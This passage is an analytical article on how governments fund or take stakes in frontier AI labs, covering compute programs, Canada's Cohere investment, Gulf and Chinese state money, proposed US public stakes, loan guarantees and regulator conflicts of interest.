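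The comparison is rough because Anthropic's rent includes SpaceX's profit, while the department owns many of its machines and pays for much of their upkeep under other budget headings. The department's scientific computing program, which runs two of the three fastest supercomputers on the November 2025 world ranking, received another $1.12 billion in 2026, less than a month of Anthropic's rent. Adding the program's funding to the AI budget brings the total to about $2 billion, though this counts some spending twice.

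A state-funded lab might also need less compute than Anthropic, because it would not have to answer millions of customers' questions. If half of the capacity Anthropic rents from SpaceX serves customers, the other half would still cost $7.5 billion a year, more than eight times the department's AI spending. SpaceX is also only one of Anthropic's suppliers. If the Genesis Mission's entire $5 billion in federal commitments were cash and all of it went to Anthropic, it would pay the full SpaceX rent for four months.

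### Europe and Britain

The European Union's plan is closer to the scale of a frontier lab. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a fund for AI "gigafactories" with an investment target of €20 billion, though the EU had not set that much aside. Each gigafactory would have about 100,000 advanced chips, the same number as Solstice. The Commission had received 76 expressions of interest by June. It proposed that the EU pay up to 17 percent of the cost of each site's computing equipment and that host countries at least match that contribution. Private investors would supply most of the rest and would want paying customers. A European lab would therefore probably rent capacity at a gigafactory, perhaps at a subsidized price.

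Europe has given public compute to model developers. Mistral, the best-known European lab, thanked the operators of Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy, in its 2023 paper on its first model. In 2024, the European Commission awarded four startups a combined 8 million hours of chip time on Leonardo and a similar machine in Finland. At $2 an hour, that would be worth about $16 million. That much compute is useful to a company with no product yet, but Mistral later raised far more from private investors.

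Britain's main public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, opened fully in July 2025. It cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips, about half as many as Equinox. The University of Bristol runs it, and researchers and smaller companies can apply to use it. The government's AI Security Institute gets priority and uses it to test the leading labs' models for dangerous abilities.

The British government promised in January 2025 to expand its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030, but its recent record is a reason for caution. In August 2024, weeks after taking office, it shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, saying that the previous government had announced them without providing the money. These included an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, which ministers revived in June 2025 with up to £750 million. A ten-month delay is tolerable for a university but would leave a frontier lab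 behind its competitors.

### Federal land and faster permits

Governments can also help labs get data centers built sooner. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centers and to make federal land available for them. The Energy Department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge, as places where private developers could build data centers and power plants to supply them. Argonne announced Equinox and Solstice under the same order. Britain has designated "AI growth zones" with quicker planning decisions and better access to electricity.

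This costs the government little and could be very valuable to a lab short of power. But the developer still pays for the building, the chips and the electricity, and it recovers the money from labs, which recover it from customers and investors. Loan guarantees and tax credits can make construction cheaper without changing who ultimately pays. A lab that gets its data center a year early also has an extra year of capacity to sell, so this kind of help doesn't reduce the pressure to release products.

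A government can attach conditions to the use of its land, as it can to contracts. President Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure required developers on federal sites to bring enough new clean power to match their needs. Trump revoked it six months later.

### The argument for public AI

Many advocates of public computing do not want to fund the leading labs. *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) defines public AI as publicly accessible models that governments or other public bodies fund, provide and govern. It could be a chatbot that anyone may use, a national agency comparable to a health service, or something like a library that offers access to many models.

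Advocates of public AI argue that officials learn things from building AI that they can't learn from regulating it. Scientists could study the inner workings of a public model, which private companies rarely allow. Citizens could influence it through elections and public hearings. A basic public service would also limit the harm a dominant company could do by raising its prices or changing its policies.

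The main risk, as Vincent and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody will use a public model unless it can compete with private ones. They reply that even an unpopular model would train officials and give scientists something to study. That is a reasonable defense of a small research program, but a weak one for spending billions a year to keep up with the frontier. A public body could avoid much of the cost by running a model that someone else has trained, an option Vincent and colleagues also allow. But it would then have much less say in how the model was made, and that say is a large part of the case for public AI.

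*Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2025) proposes a narrower role for the government, which it says "cannot, and should not, attempt to compete with private industry." The paper argues that the government should provide compute to universities, small businesses, local governments and others that can't afford their own, and fund research that companies neglect because it promises no quick profit. Independent experts also need powerful computers to test the labs' models, and the labs have little reason to provide that computing power to potential competitors.

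Most of these writers are academic computer scientists, whose field would receive much of the money. But Andrew Barto is a good example for their case. He used NSF grants for decades to study reinforcement learning, a way of training software by reward, which every major lab now uses. Such grants have helped the labs a great deal without covering any of their costs. Taufer and colleagues also warn against buying chips only once, because a public computer soon becomes obsolete and the government has to keep paying to replace it.

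Public AI could still bring a frontier lab some income if a government hired the lab to build or run a public model. Vincent and colleagues point out that governments have long experience choosing contractors for large scientific projects, such as the COVID-19 vaccines. But the lab would be helping to create a cheap alternative to its own product, so it would probably ask for enough money to cover the sales it expected to lose, or insist on keeping its best methods to itself.

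## States as shareholders: Canada, the Gulf and China

Frontier labs get little from public computing programs, but several governments have bought shares in AI developers. The developer doesn't have to repay the money and can spend it on compute before it has sold anything. But the shares gain value only if the company grows, so a government that wants a return also wants the company to find customers.

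### Canada's stake in Cohere

On October 29, 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney announced that Canada would invest up to C$1.6 billion, about US$1.14 billion, in Cohere, a Toronto company that sells AI models to businesses and governments. The technology news site BetaKit, in *Why Canada's Cohere stake has struck a nerve* (2026), calls this probably the largest federal purchase of shares in a single private technology company. Cohere had already received federal help. In March 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) finalized up to C$240 million for a C$725 million computing project. That September the federal Business Development Bank joined a funding round that valued Cohere at about US$7 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025).

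The Canadian government has not said how much of Cohere it will own, but its stake can be estimated from the price of the funding round. *Frontier fatalism* (Dina, 2026) reports that Cohere wants to raise up to C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion. At that price, the government's C$1.6 billion would buy about 4.5 percent of the company. This assumes that Canada is buying the same kind of shares as the other investors, which nobody outside the deal can confirm. The state-owned corporation that negotiated for the government declined to give McIntyre the terms (*Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment*, 2026). Evan Solomon, the AI minister, discussed the secrecy in late November in BetaKit's *Q&A* (2026), whose introduction warns taxpayers not to expect more details.

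The government has published what Cohere promised in return. According to the prime minister's office, in *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), the company will:

- create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada by 2030
- commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030
- stay incorporated and headquartered in Canada
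- invest in Canadian research partnerships and create opportunities for students
- keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

The computing pledge alone is slightly larger than the government's maximum investment. It may not have changed Cohere's plans much, because the company intends to spend C$4 billion on research and infrastructure by the end of 2031 (Trinh, 2026, *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*).

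Unlike the Pentagon's conditions, which were about how the military could use a model, Canada's are mostly about where Cohere hires and builds. None of the published promises gives the public access to Cohere's models or affects when Cohere releases them. The safety promise only continues work that Cohere was already doing.

Canada will pay in stages and Cohere will report on its progress, so the government can presumably withhold money if the company falls short. After the last payment, it loses that leverage. Its 4.5 percent stake would not let it stop Cohere from moving to the United States or selling itself, unless the secret terms include a veto. Canada could still block a foreign takeover under its investment law, but it had that power before it bought any shares.

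### Digital sovereignty and its critics

The deal is meant to give Canada digital sovereignty, so that its government, banks and hospitals do not have to rely on foreign companies for the AI they need. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States and China hold 90 percent of the world's computing power, and names Cohere and France's Mistral as almost the only prominent developers of large models elsewhere. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, argues that democracies should stop renting critical AI from a few foreign suppliers, and the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic had just illustrated the risk of doing so.

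Cohere's customers can run its models on their own machines, which protects them if a foreign supplier cuts off service. But Cohere itself still depends on foreign companies. It recently merged with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, and the companies of Schwarz Group, a large German retailer, are leading its new funding round. Its other investors include Nvidia and Prosperity7, the venture capital arm of Saudi Arabia's state oil company. A government that wants its AI free of American control also needs chips, and the best ones come from American companies under American export rules.

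Solomon also wants to keep successful companies from leaving. He complained to BetaKit that Canada starts companies and then "we lose the IP and the company headquarters" to someone else. In the same interview, BetaKit brought up Taalas, a chip company that the American company AMD had acquired.

Adam Chambers, a Conservative member of parliament, asked McIntyre what gap the government was trying to fill. Canada has large pension funds and plenty of technology investors, and he thought good terms should have attracted them. His question is reasonable, since other investors are supposed to supply as much as C$5.4 billion of the same round. Cohere probably could have raised most of the money without the government. If so, Canada was paying for the promises about jobs and location, which are hard to value while the penalties for breaking them are secret. Chambers's colleague Leslyn Lewis asked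 what would happen if Cohere broke its promises or somebody bought it.

Lucy Hargreaves of the advocacy group Build Canada objected that the government is becoming "the owner, the funder, the customer and the regulator of the same companies" (quoted in Soltys, 2026, *Why Canada invested in Cohere*). A safety rule that delayed Cohere's next model would now also reduce the value of the government's shares. Private investors have the same reason to dislike delays, but they don't write the rules. The same conflict may arise with other technology companies, because Solomon has said Canada will take stakes in them.

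The money leaves Cohere as dependent on customers as before. Anthropic pays SpaceX more for one month of computing capacity than Canada has offered Cohere in total. Cohere says its recurring revenue grew more than 165 percent in the year to September and that it now has 300 customers, 20 times as many as a year earlier. Carney presented the investment as a way for Cohere to compete around the world, with Canadians sharing in the profits.

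### Gulf funds in American labs

The Gulf states have invested in much larger funding rounds. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company founded in 2024, has put money into OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Bu Shuqing reports in Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial site, that the state fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 back MGX. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), a state fund, owns shares in Anthropic and invested in xAI.

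The table shows the main rounds. The information on MGX's roles in 2026 comes from Ya Libnan's *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026).

| Round | Lab | Total raised ($ billions) | Abu Dhabi and Qatari investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | OpenAI | 6.6 | MGX |
| December 2024 | xAI | 6 | MGX, QIA |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | 13 | QIA |
| January 2026 | xAI | 20 | MGX, QIA |
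| February 2026 | Anthropic | 30 | MGX (co-leader), QIA |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | 122 | MGX (co-leader) |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | 65 | MGX |

These totals include money from all investors, so they can be misleading, and the funds rarely say how much they put in themselves. In OpenAI's round, Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank pledged $110 billion of the $122 billion, so MGX and all the other investors together supplied about $12 billion. Saudi Arabia has disclosed the size of its largest investment in a lab. Humain, its state-owned AI company, said that it put $3 billion into xAI shortly before SpaceX acquired the lab.

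MGX has more to spend. It closed a $49 billion AI fund this summer, but much of the money comes from outside investors. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) describes the fund as Abu Dhabi's first large appeal to such investors, who according to Bu include pension funds and other institutions. They will expect a return, so MGX has less freedom to support a lab for political reasons than a fund that spends only oil revenue. Bu also reports that MGX plans to invest up to $10 billion a year. That is two-thirds of what Anthropic pays SpaceX annually, and MGX has to spread it over several labs, data centers and chip companies.

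The known rules at all three labs leave Gulf investors with little control, although the funds have not published their voting rights. Anthropic's founders hold a special share that will let them largely run the company indefinitely, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board. Musk has most of the votes at SpaceX, xAI's parent.

*From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese) reports that MGX had a $20 billion gain on Anthropic after the company went public in November. Anthropic was worth around $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, so a gain of that size suggests that MGX owns a little over 1 percent. Abu Dhabi may get more influence from its relationship with the company than from its votes as a shareholder. *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) notes that a UAE delegation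 was seeking closer ties with American companies at the time of the listing.

### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic had previously turned down Saudi investment, according to a CNBC report cited by American Bazaar, and Amodei had argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. But in July 2025 he told employees, in a message obtained by WIRED, that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, he thought the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest and that staying at the frontier without it would be "substantially harder." He admitted that the deals would enrich dictators and said he was "not thrilled about it."

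Amodei planned to take money without giving the investors any role in the company. He recognized that a fund that might join the next round has some influence even without a vote, because the lab has a reason to keep it happy. He proposed to see how much Anthropic could raise on purely financial terms and to refuse any other terms. There is no public evidence that MGX or QIA has asked for more, but such requests would normally be private.

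By the fall of 2026, Anthropic seemed to need Gulf money much less than Amodei had feared. By Mowshowitz's reading of its share filing, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. In the first half of the year, its business brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent. Even if MGX had invested its entire $49 billion fund in Anthropic, the company could have returned the money and kept more than $80 billion.

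In July 2025 Amodei could not count on the next year's sales, so it would be unfair to conclude that he was wrong. Unspent cash also helps Anthropic secure compute. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases, and Mowshowitz puts all of Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Cloud companies and landlords would be unlikely to sign contracts that large with a lab that had no reserves. The $131 billion covers about a sixth of the $800 billion, so Anthropic will need a great deal of revenue to pay the rest.

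Amodei argued in 2025 that a lab without Gulf money would fall behind labs that took it. On that reasoning, state investment makes the race more expensive for everyone, so each lab needs more customers to keep up. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic would slow its development only if the whole industry did.

### Data centers in the Gulf

The Gulf states also want data centers at home. MGX was one of the four original investors in Stargate, the venture OpenAI announced in January 2025 to build up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States. That May, OpenAI and G42 announced a Stargate site in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. G42 would build the site, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. In return, the UAE promised to finance American data centers at least as large as the ones it got. In November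 2025, Humain announced plans for a 500-megawatt site in Saudi Arabia for xAI.

These deals give labs access to the Gulf's cheap energy and to governments that can approve a huge site in weeks, advantages that money alone might not buy quickly. The Gulf states get advanced American chips, which they can import only with the US government's permission. Owning shares in American labs and paying for American data centers presumably makes that permission easier to get.

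A lab takes a greater risk by putting a data center in a country than by selling shares to its government. An investor with 1 percent can sell its shares or skip the next funding round. A government with a lab's servers on its territory could seize them or cut their power, and might try to steal the models stored there. Amodei objected to large training centers in the Middle East for this reason, even as he sought the region's money. He considered it dangerous to let authoritarian governments host such an important part of the AI supply chain.

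### Chinese cities and Zhipu

In China, much of the state money comes from cities that compete to attract AI companies. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models and grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, raised money from four of these cities in 2025.

| City | Date | Investment from city-owned companies and funds (millions of yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou | March 2025 | 1,000 |
| Zhuhai | March 2025 | 500 |
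| Chengdu | March 2025 | 300 |
| Shanghai | July 2025 | 1,000 |

The four cities' total of 2.8 billion yuan, about $390 million, was about nine times Zhipu's 2024 revenue, which the company's prospectus reports as 312 million yuan. But Zhipu spent 2.2 billion yuan on research and development that year, mostly on compute, so the money would have covered about 15 months of research at that rate. Research spending was already rising fast and reached 1.6 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 alone.

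Cities generally want local offices, jobs and tax revenue in return for their money. Hangzhou, for example, invested in Zhipu partly to help it serve businesses in the surrounding province. Canada's conditions are similar, but a Chinese company can raise money from several cities by opening an office in each.

In January 2025 the national government set up its own fund, the National AI Industry Investment Fund, with 60 billion yuan (about $8.2 billion). It can invest anywhere in the industry, from chips to applications. Its total capital is about an eighth of what Anthropic raised in May 2026.

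Chinese cities also subsidize compute with vouchers that cover part of a startup's bill for renting capacity from an approved data center. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that at least 17 city governments had promised such vouchers, typically worth $140,000 to $280,000 each. Shanghai announced a larger program in July 2025, with 600 million yuan for computing and another 400 million for using models and buying data. Vouchers help a small company try out an idea but do little for a developer that needs thousands of advanced chips, because American export controls limit how many China can buy at any price.

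Zhipu went public in Hong Kong on January 8, 2026, and raised HK$4.35 billion (about $560 million), more than all four cities together had provided the year before. The cities' money had helped Zhipu survive until it could go public. It then had to persuade its new shareholders that its sales would catch up with its losses.

State ownership matters less for control in China than elsewhere, because developers must register their models with the internet regulator before offering them to the public, whoever owns the company. Zhipu's government ties have hurt it abroad. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put the company on an export blacklist, saying its research helped modernize China's military.

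### DeepSeek's private patron

DeepSeek, the Chinese lab that most alarmed its American rivals, started without state money. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 and funded it through High-Flyer, the hedge fund he had built in Hangzhou. High-Flyer used AI to trade shares and had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before American export controls cut off the supply. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model close to OpenAI's best public one, and let anyone download it for free.

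At that point DeepSeek depended less on customers than Zhipu did. It sold access to its models at very low prices, and Liang said in a 2024 interview that he had no plans to raise money soon and that his problem was getting chips. High-Flyer's trading profits funded DeepSeek much as a generous government might fund another lab, but DeepSeek had only one owner to satisfy and made no promises about jobs or headquarters.

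Few labs could copy this. Liang already owned a successful fund and a large stock of chips, and DeepSeek was unusually economical. It said the final training run for V3, the model underlying R1, cost $5.6 million, not counting the purchase of chips or earlier experiments. A patron with Liang's resources could not pay for the computing that Anthropic now rents. The state still took an interest in DeepSeek despite its private funding, and a month after R1 appeared, Liang was among the business leaders at a meeting with President Xi Jinping.

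### Sales and stock-market listings

Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Zhipu all took state investment, and all five kept selling their products. Three went public in 2026: Zhipu in January, xAI in June as part of SpaceX, and Anthropic in November. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's S-1*, expects OpenAI to follow in 2027. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said in 2025 that the company would go public soon.

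State funds also bought into some of these listings. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, another of the emirate's funds, was an early buyer in the listing of MiniMax, a Chinese competitor of Zhipu that listed a day after it. Wallstreetcn reported in June that the Saudi, Qatari and Kuwaiti state funds were putting billions into SpaceX's offering.

A listing weakens the influence that worried Amodei, because a company that can sell shares to the public depends less on whether one fund joins its next round. It also makes it easier for the fund to leave. MGX would previously have needed a private buyer for its Anthropic shares, but it can sell them on the market after any restrictions on early investors expire. Anthropic would keep the cash it had already received, but a large sale could lower its share price and make it harder to raise more money.

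## Proposed US government stakes in AI labs, and loan guarantees

Canada and the Gulf funds paid for their shares in AI labs. Under the main American proposals of 2026, the labs would give shares to the government or the public for nothing. News reports call both arrangements "government stakes," but only a purchase gives a lab money for compute. A loan guarantee gets the lab cheaper loans, and the government pays only if the lab defaults.

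### Intel's grants become shares

In August 2025 the Trump administration took a 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. The money came from grants that the government had awarded Intel but not yet paid, mostly under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. The administration used it to buy shares at $20.47 each, about $4 below the market price. betterthanrandom's *Wind of change* points out that this required no legislation and no new money.

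The newsletter describes the holding as passive, with no board seats or voting rights. According to Intel's announcement, however, the government can vote its shares but agreed to side with Intel's board on most matters.

The exchange gave Intel much of the cash sooner, and Intel no longer had to meet construction milestones to earn it. But its shareholders gave up a tenth of the company for money they had expected Intel to get for free.

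The government has done very well on its Intel stake, which was worth about $52 billion by the summer of 2026, when Intel traded around $120 a share. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) cautions that chip stocks generally rose over the same period.

Quartz (2026) counted at least 10 federal ownership deals since Trump's return to office, and their terms vary. In return for approval of its merger with Nippon Steel, US Steel gave the government a "golden share" that lets it veto plant closures and some other decisions. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) says it is unclear whether officials would want similar powers over AI developers.

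### OpenAI's 5 percent

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI companies and pay the returns to citizens. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had been raising versions of the idea with the Trump administration since early 2025. On June 5, Trump told reporters that a public stake in the leading AI companies could be "a beautiful thing." Five days later, he promised to meet "12 or 15 executives" about it and said the public would "become very rich." Vice President JD Vance said Trump preferred "pre-distribution," or giving people assets that may grow instead of sending them cash later (Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*).

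The Financial Times reported on July 2 that OpenAI had proposed giving the US government a 5 percent stake in the company, worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion. OpenAI wanted other American developers to give similar stakes, though Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether they would agree. A 5 percent stake in Anthropic would have been worth $48.25 billion at the time. The proposal was modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend.

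Anthropic has not publicly endorsed the plan. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*, an unnamed source told Reuters that the company and the administration had not discussed a stake, and Anthropic declined to comment. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei published an essay in June arguing that the government should promise economic support to people whom AI harms financially. Anthropic also proposed "universal pre-distributive capital accounts," with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens. These accounts could hold shares in many companies without the government owning any part of Anthropic.

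### Sanders's call for half

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, has proposed a compulsory stake ten times as large. His bill, introduced on June 18, would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in shares, on the stock of AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales (Roll Call (2026)). Companies with other large businesses would have to split off their AI operations, so that the public would own half of the AI business itself.

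Under the legislation described in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, a seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and could block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders wants Americans to be able to slow AI down. The fund would distribute 5 percent of its value each year, or $350 billion, a little over $1,000 per person.

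The yearly payment could work against the power to slow AI down. A lab that spends everything it earns on compute pays no dividends, so the commission would have to sell shares or press the companies to pay out cash. Either way, it would need the companies to keep growing. If it sold enough shares to cover the full $350 billion, the public's stake in the companies would also fall below half after the first year.

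If AI stocks fell, the fund would lose half of whatever the companies lost, and the payments to households would shrink. Sanders's office says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses, but this is true only in the sense that the government would not owe anyone money.

Critics quoted by The Center Square say the bill would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive AI work abroad. Taking existing shareholders' stock does not by itself reduce a lab's cash, but the lab would lose funding later if investors suspected that the "one-time" tax might return and refused to buy new shares at a good price. A lab that raises tens of billions of dollars a year could not easily replace that funding.

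### Gifts to children's accounts

Trump's meeting with the executives does not seem to have taken place. Semafor's *SpaceX, US government discuss stock donation for Trump Accounts*, published in late June, reported that his cabinet was split over where donated shares should go. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned pool of investments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the federal investment accounts for children. Neither OpenAI nor the administration has announced an agreement on the 5 percent plan since July.

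Bessent's version has made more progress. A parent or guardian manages each Trump Account, and the government contributes $1,000 for citizens born from 2025 through 2028. On November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Bessent said that one of its founders would soon make a large gift to the accounts, but he gave neither a name nor an amount (EconoTimes, *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation*, 2026). Five days later SpaceX, xAI's parent, pledged one share to every active account, and Musk promised to match it (Sinkewicz, *Elon Musk, SpaceX pledge major stock donations to active Trump Accounts*, 2026). By December 1, the accounts held more than $9 billion in total (White House, *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion*, 2026).

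The government gets no shares or votes from these gifts, and the labs get no capital.

### What a lab gets for donated shares

| Arrangement | What the government puts in | What the company gets | Government's votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 2025 | $8.9 billion in grants already awarded | Cash sooner, with fewer conditions | Mostly follow the board |
| OpenAI's 5 percent idea | Nothing | No cash | Not settled |
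| Sanders's 50 percent tax | Nothing | No cash | Controlled by a public commission |
| SpaceX's gift to Trump Accounts | Nothing | No cash | None |
| Loan guarantee | A promise to repay lenders | Cheaper loans | Usually none |

A lab that donates shares gives up the money it could have raised by selling them. When Anthropic listed on the stock market, it sold roughly 6 percent of itself for about $91.6 billion, enough to pay its rent to SpaceX for six years. If OpenAI had given the government a 5 percent stake in July, its existing shareholders would have lost $42.6 billion and the company would have had no more money for chips.

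The offer's most likely benefit to OpenAI was political. A week before the July report, OpenAI had delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. The Commerce Department had just lifted the June order that took Anthropic's newest models offline. Both companies were preparing to go public and needed to reassure investors that the government would not block their products. An investor in both companies told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favor.

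The gift might also have been a hedge against Sanders's bill for a 50 percent tax. Giving up 5 percent makes financial sense for shareholders if it lowers the chance of that tax by more than ten percentage points. That is a lot to expect, since the bill was already unlikely to pass. The gift could even make a larger, compulsory transfer more likely by establishing that the public is entitled to a share.

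If OpenAI gave the government shares as a gift, no contract would oblige the government to approve the company's next model, and a new president could disregard the gift. Anthropic got its models back online at the end of June without giving up any shares and, if the unnamed source is right, without discussing doing so.

Donated shares could bring in money indirectly. The Decoder warns that a government shareholder would have a direct incentive to rescue a failing lab with taxpayers' money. Lenders might expect such a rescue and charge less interest, as they did with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies that the government took over in 2008. But even if a government stake cut OpenAI's interest rate by half a percentage point on $100 billion of debt, it would save the company only $500 million a year, and OpenAI would need 85 years to recover the value of the donated shares.

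### The backstop dispute

OpenAI had already learned how unpopular explicit government support could be. At a Wall Street Journal event in November 2025, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company might pay for chips with help from banks, private equity and perhaps a government "backstop," a guarantee that would lower the cost of borrowing and let the company borrow more against its equipment. By then, OpenAI had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion on infrastructure over eight years, and its annual revenue was roughly $20 billion.

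Many people took Friar to be asking for a bailout. She wrote within hours that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied her point. Altman said the next day that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. He argued that if it made bad bets, the market should deal with the failure. He acknowledged one exception, saying that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories.

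David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. He said the country had at least five major frontier companies, and if one failed, others would take its place. He added that he didn't think anyone had really asked for a bailout, but that the administration did want to make permits and power easier to get.

In a letter to the White House in late October, OpenAI had asked the government to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, servers and electrical equipment. It also recommended grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers in the AI supply chain. Altman's denial was narrowly accurate, since OpenAI did not request guarantees for its own debts in the letter. But OpenAI would have been one of the largest beneficiaries of a data center credit, at least through lower rents.

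### What a guarantee would save

Suppose a lab borrows $100 billion for ten years and repays all the principal at the end. If lenders charge 7 percent interest without a guarantee and 5 percent with one, the guarantee cuts the lab's annual interest from $7 billion to $5 billion, saving it $20 billion over the life of the loan. If the lab instead repaid a tenth of the debt each year, it would save about $11 billion.

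Anthropic pays SpaceX $2 billion for about seven weeks of compute. The tax credit that OpenAI requested would be worth far more, at $35 billion on $100 billion of qualifying spending. The current version of the credit pays cash even to companies that owe no tax.

Being able to borrow more, as Friar described, could matter as much as the interest rate. If a guarantee persuaded lenders to finance 80 percent of a $100 billion data center instead of 60 percent, the lab would need $20 billion less of its own money.

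The cost to the government depends on the risk of default. If the lab borrowed $100 billion from private lenders with a one-in-five chance of failing to repay, and the chips and buildings covered half of the debt, the expected loss would be $10 billion. A 1990 law on federal credit requires the government to budget for that estimated cost when it makes the guarantee, so Congress would have to appropriate about $10 billion, more than the Energy Department requested for all its science offices in 2027.

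Supporters can fairly call loan guarantees a cheap way to build strategic infrastructure, since they take a tenth of the public money that building it directly would. But part of the saving comes from moving risk to taxpayers. Private lenders charge extra for the chance that many AI companies will fail at once, and the government would bear that risk whether or not it charged for it. Chips are also poor collateral for a ten-year loan because they become obsolete within a few years.

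The lab would still owe $5 billion a year in interest, plus the principal, and the extra debt might put it under more pressure to release products on time.

A government could ask for shares in exchange for its guarantee. After Congress authorized loan guarantees for Chrysler in 1979, the company borrowed $1.2 billion with federal backing and gave the government rights to buy its stock. Chrysler repaid the loans early, and in 1983 the government sold those rights for $311 million. A similar deal with a lab would give taxpayers some of the profit in return for taking the risk, which neither OpenAI's proposed gift nor a plain guarantee would do.

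### Sharing the gains

The best argument for a public stake is that AI may make its owners enormously rich while putting other people out of work. The public can gain a lot if the government owns shares before the price rises, as it did with Intel.

But the size of the stake matters a lot. OpenAI's 5 percent, paying out at the rate in Sanders's bill, would give each American about $6 a year. If all the companies covered by his bill gave 5 percent, each American would get around $100 a year. That would not replace anyone's wages unless the companies became many times more valuable.

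*Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) reports economists' warning that the United States would have to borrow to finance a wealth fund because it runs a deficit. Norway built its fund of more than $2 trillion from oil revenue. The warning applies if the government buys shares, as Canada did. Donated shares would require no borrowing, but the fund would depend on a handful of companies in one industry.

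The government could instead tax AI profits, as AI governance adviser Kevin Bankston has urged ("JUST. TAX. THEM."). The federal corporate tax rate is 21 percent, so the government already has a larger claim on any future OpenAI profits than a 5 percent stake would provide. A tax also treats all companies alike and needs no new fund. However, a lab can be worth a trillion dollars for years before it reports a taxable profit, and the government would benefit from that value sooner if it held shares.

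### When the regulator owns shares

Critics of the American proposals worry most about the conflict of interest that Lucy Hargreaves saw in Canada's stake in Cohere. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give Washington a reason to help the company grow.

A 5 percent stake would give the government a fairly weak incentive to oppose safety delays. If a delay reduced OpenAI's July valuation by a tenth, the government would lose about $4.3 billion, less than a thousandth of its annual spending. Under Sanders's plan, a fall of a tenth across the industry would cost the public fund $700 billion. His commission would have to weigh that loss against the danger of the model, because the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, makes it responsible for both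 public safety and financial solvency. The commission would have enough votes to stop a release, but a much stronger financial incentive to allow it than the government would have with a 5 percent stake.

The money could influence an individual department more than the government as a whole. In 2025, Trump ordered the Treasury and Commerce departments to draft plans for a sovereign wealth fund. Commerce also issued the June order against Anthropic. If Commerce helped run a fund heavily invested in AI companies, the same officials could be responsible for both the fund's returns and restrictions that reduce them.

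An independent manager and a ban on voting the shares would help, but politicians would still know that voters' dividends depended on the share price. Norway avoids most of the problem by investing its fund only abroad, which a fund of American AI labs could not do. Putting the shares in Trump Accounts would remove the government as owner, but millions of parents would then have a reason to object when a regulator delayed a product.

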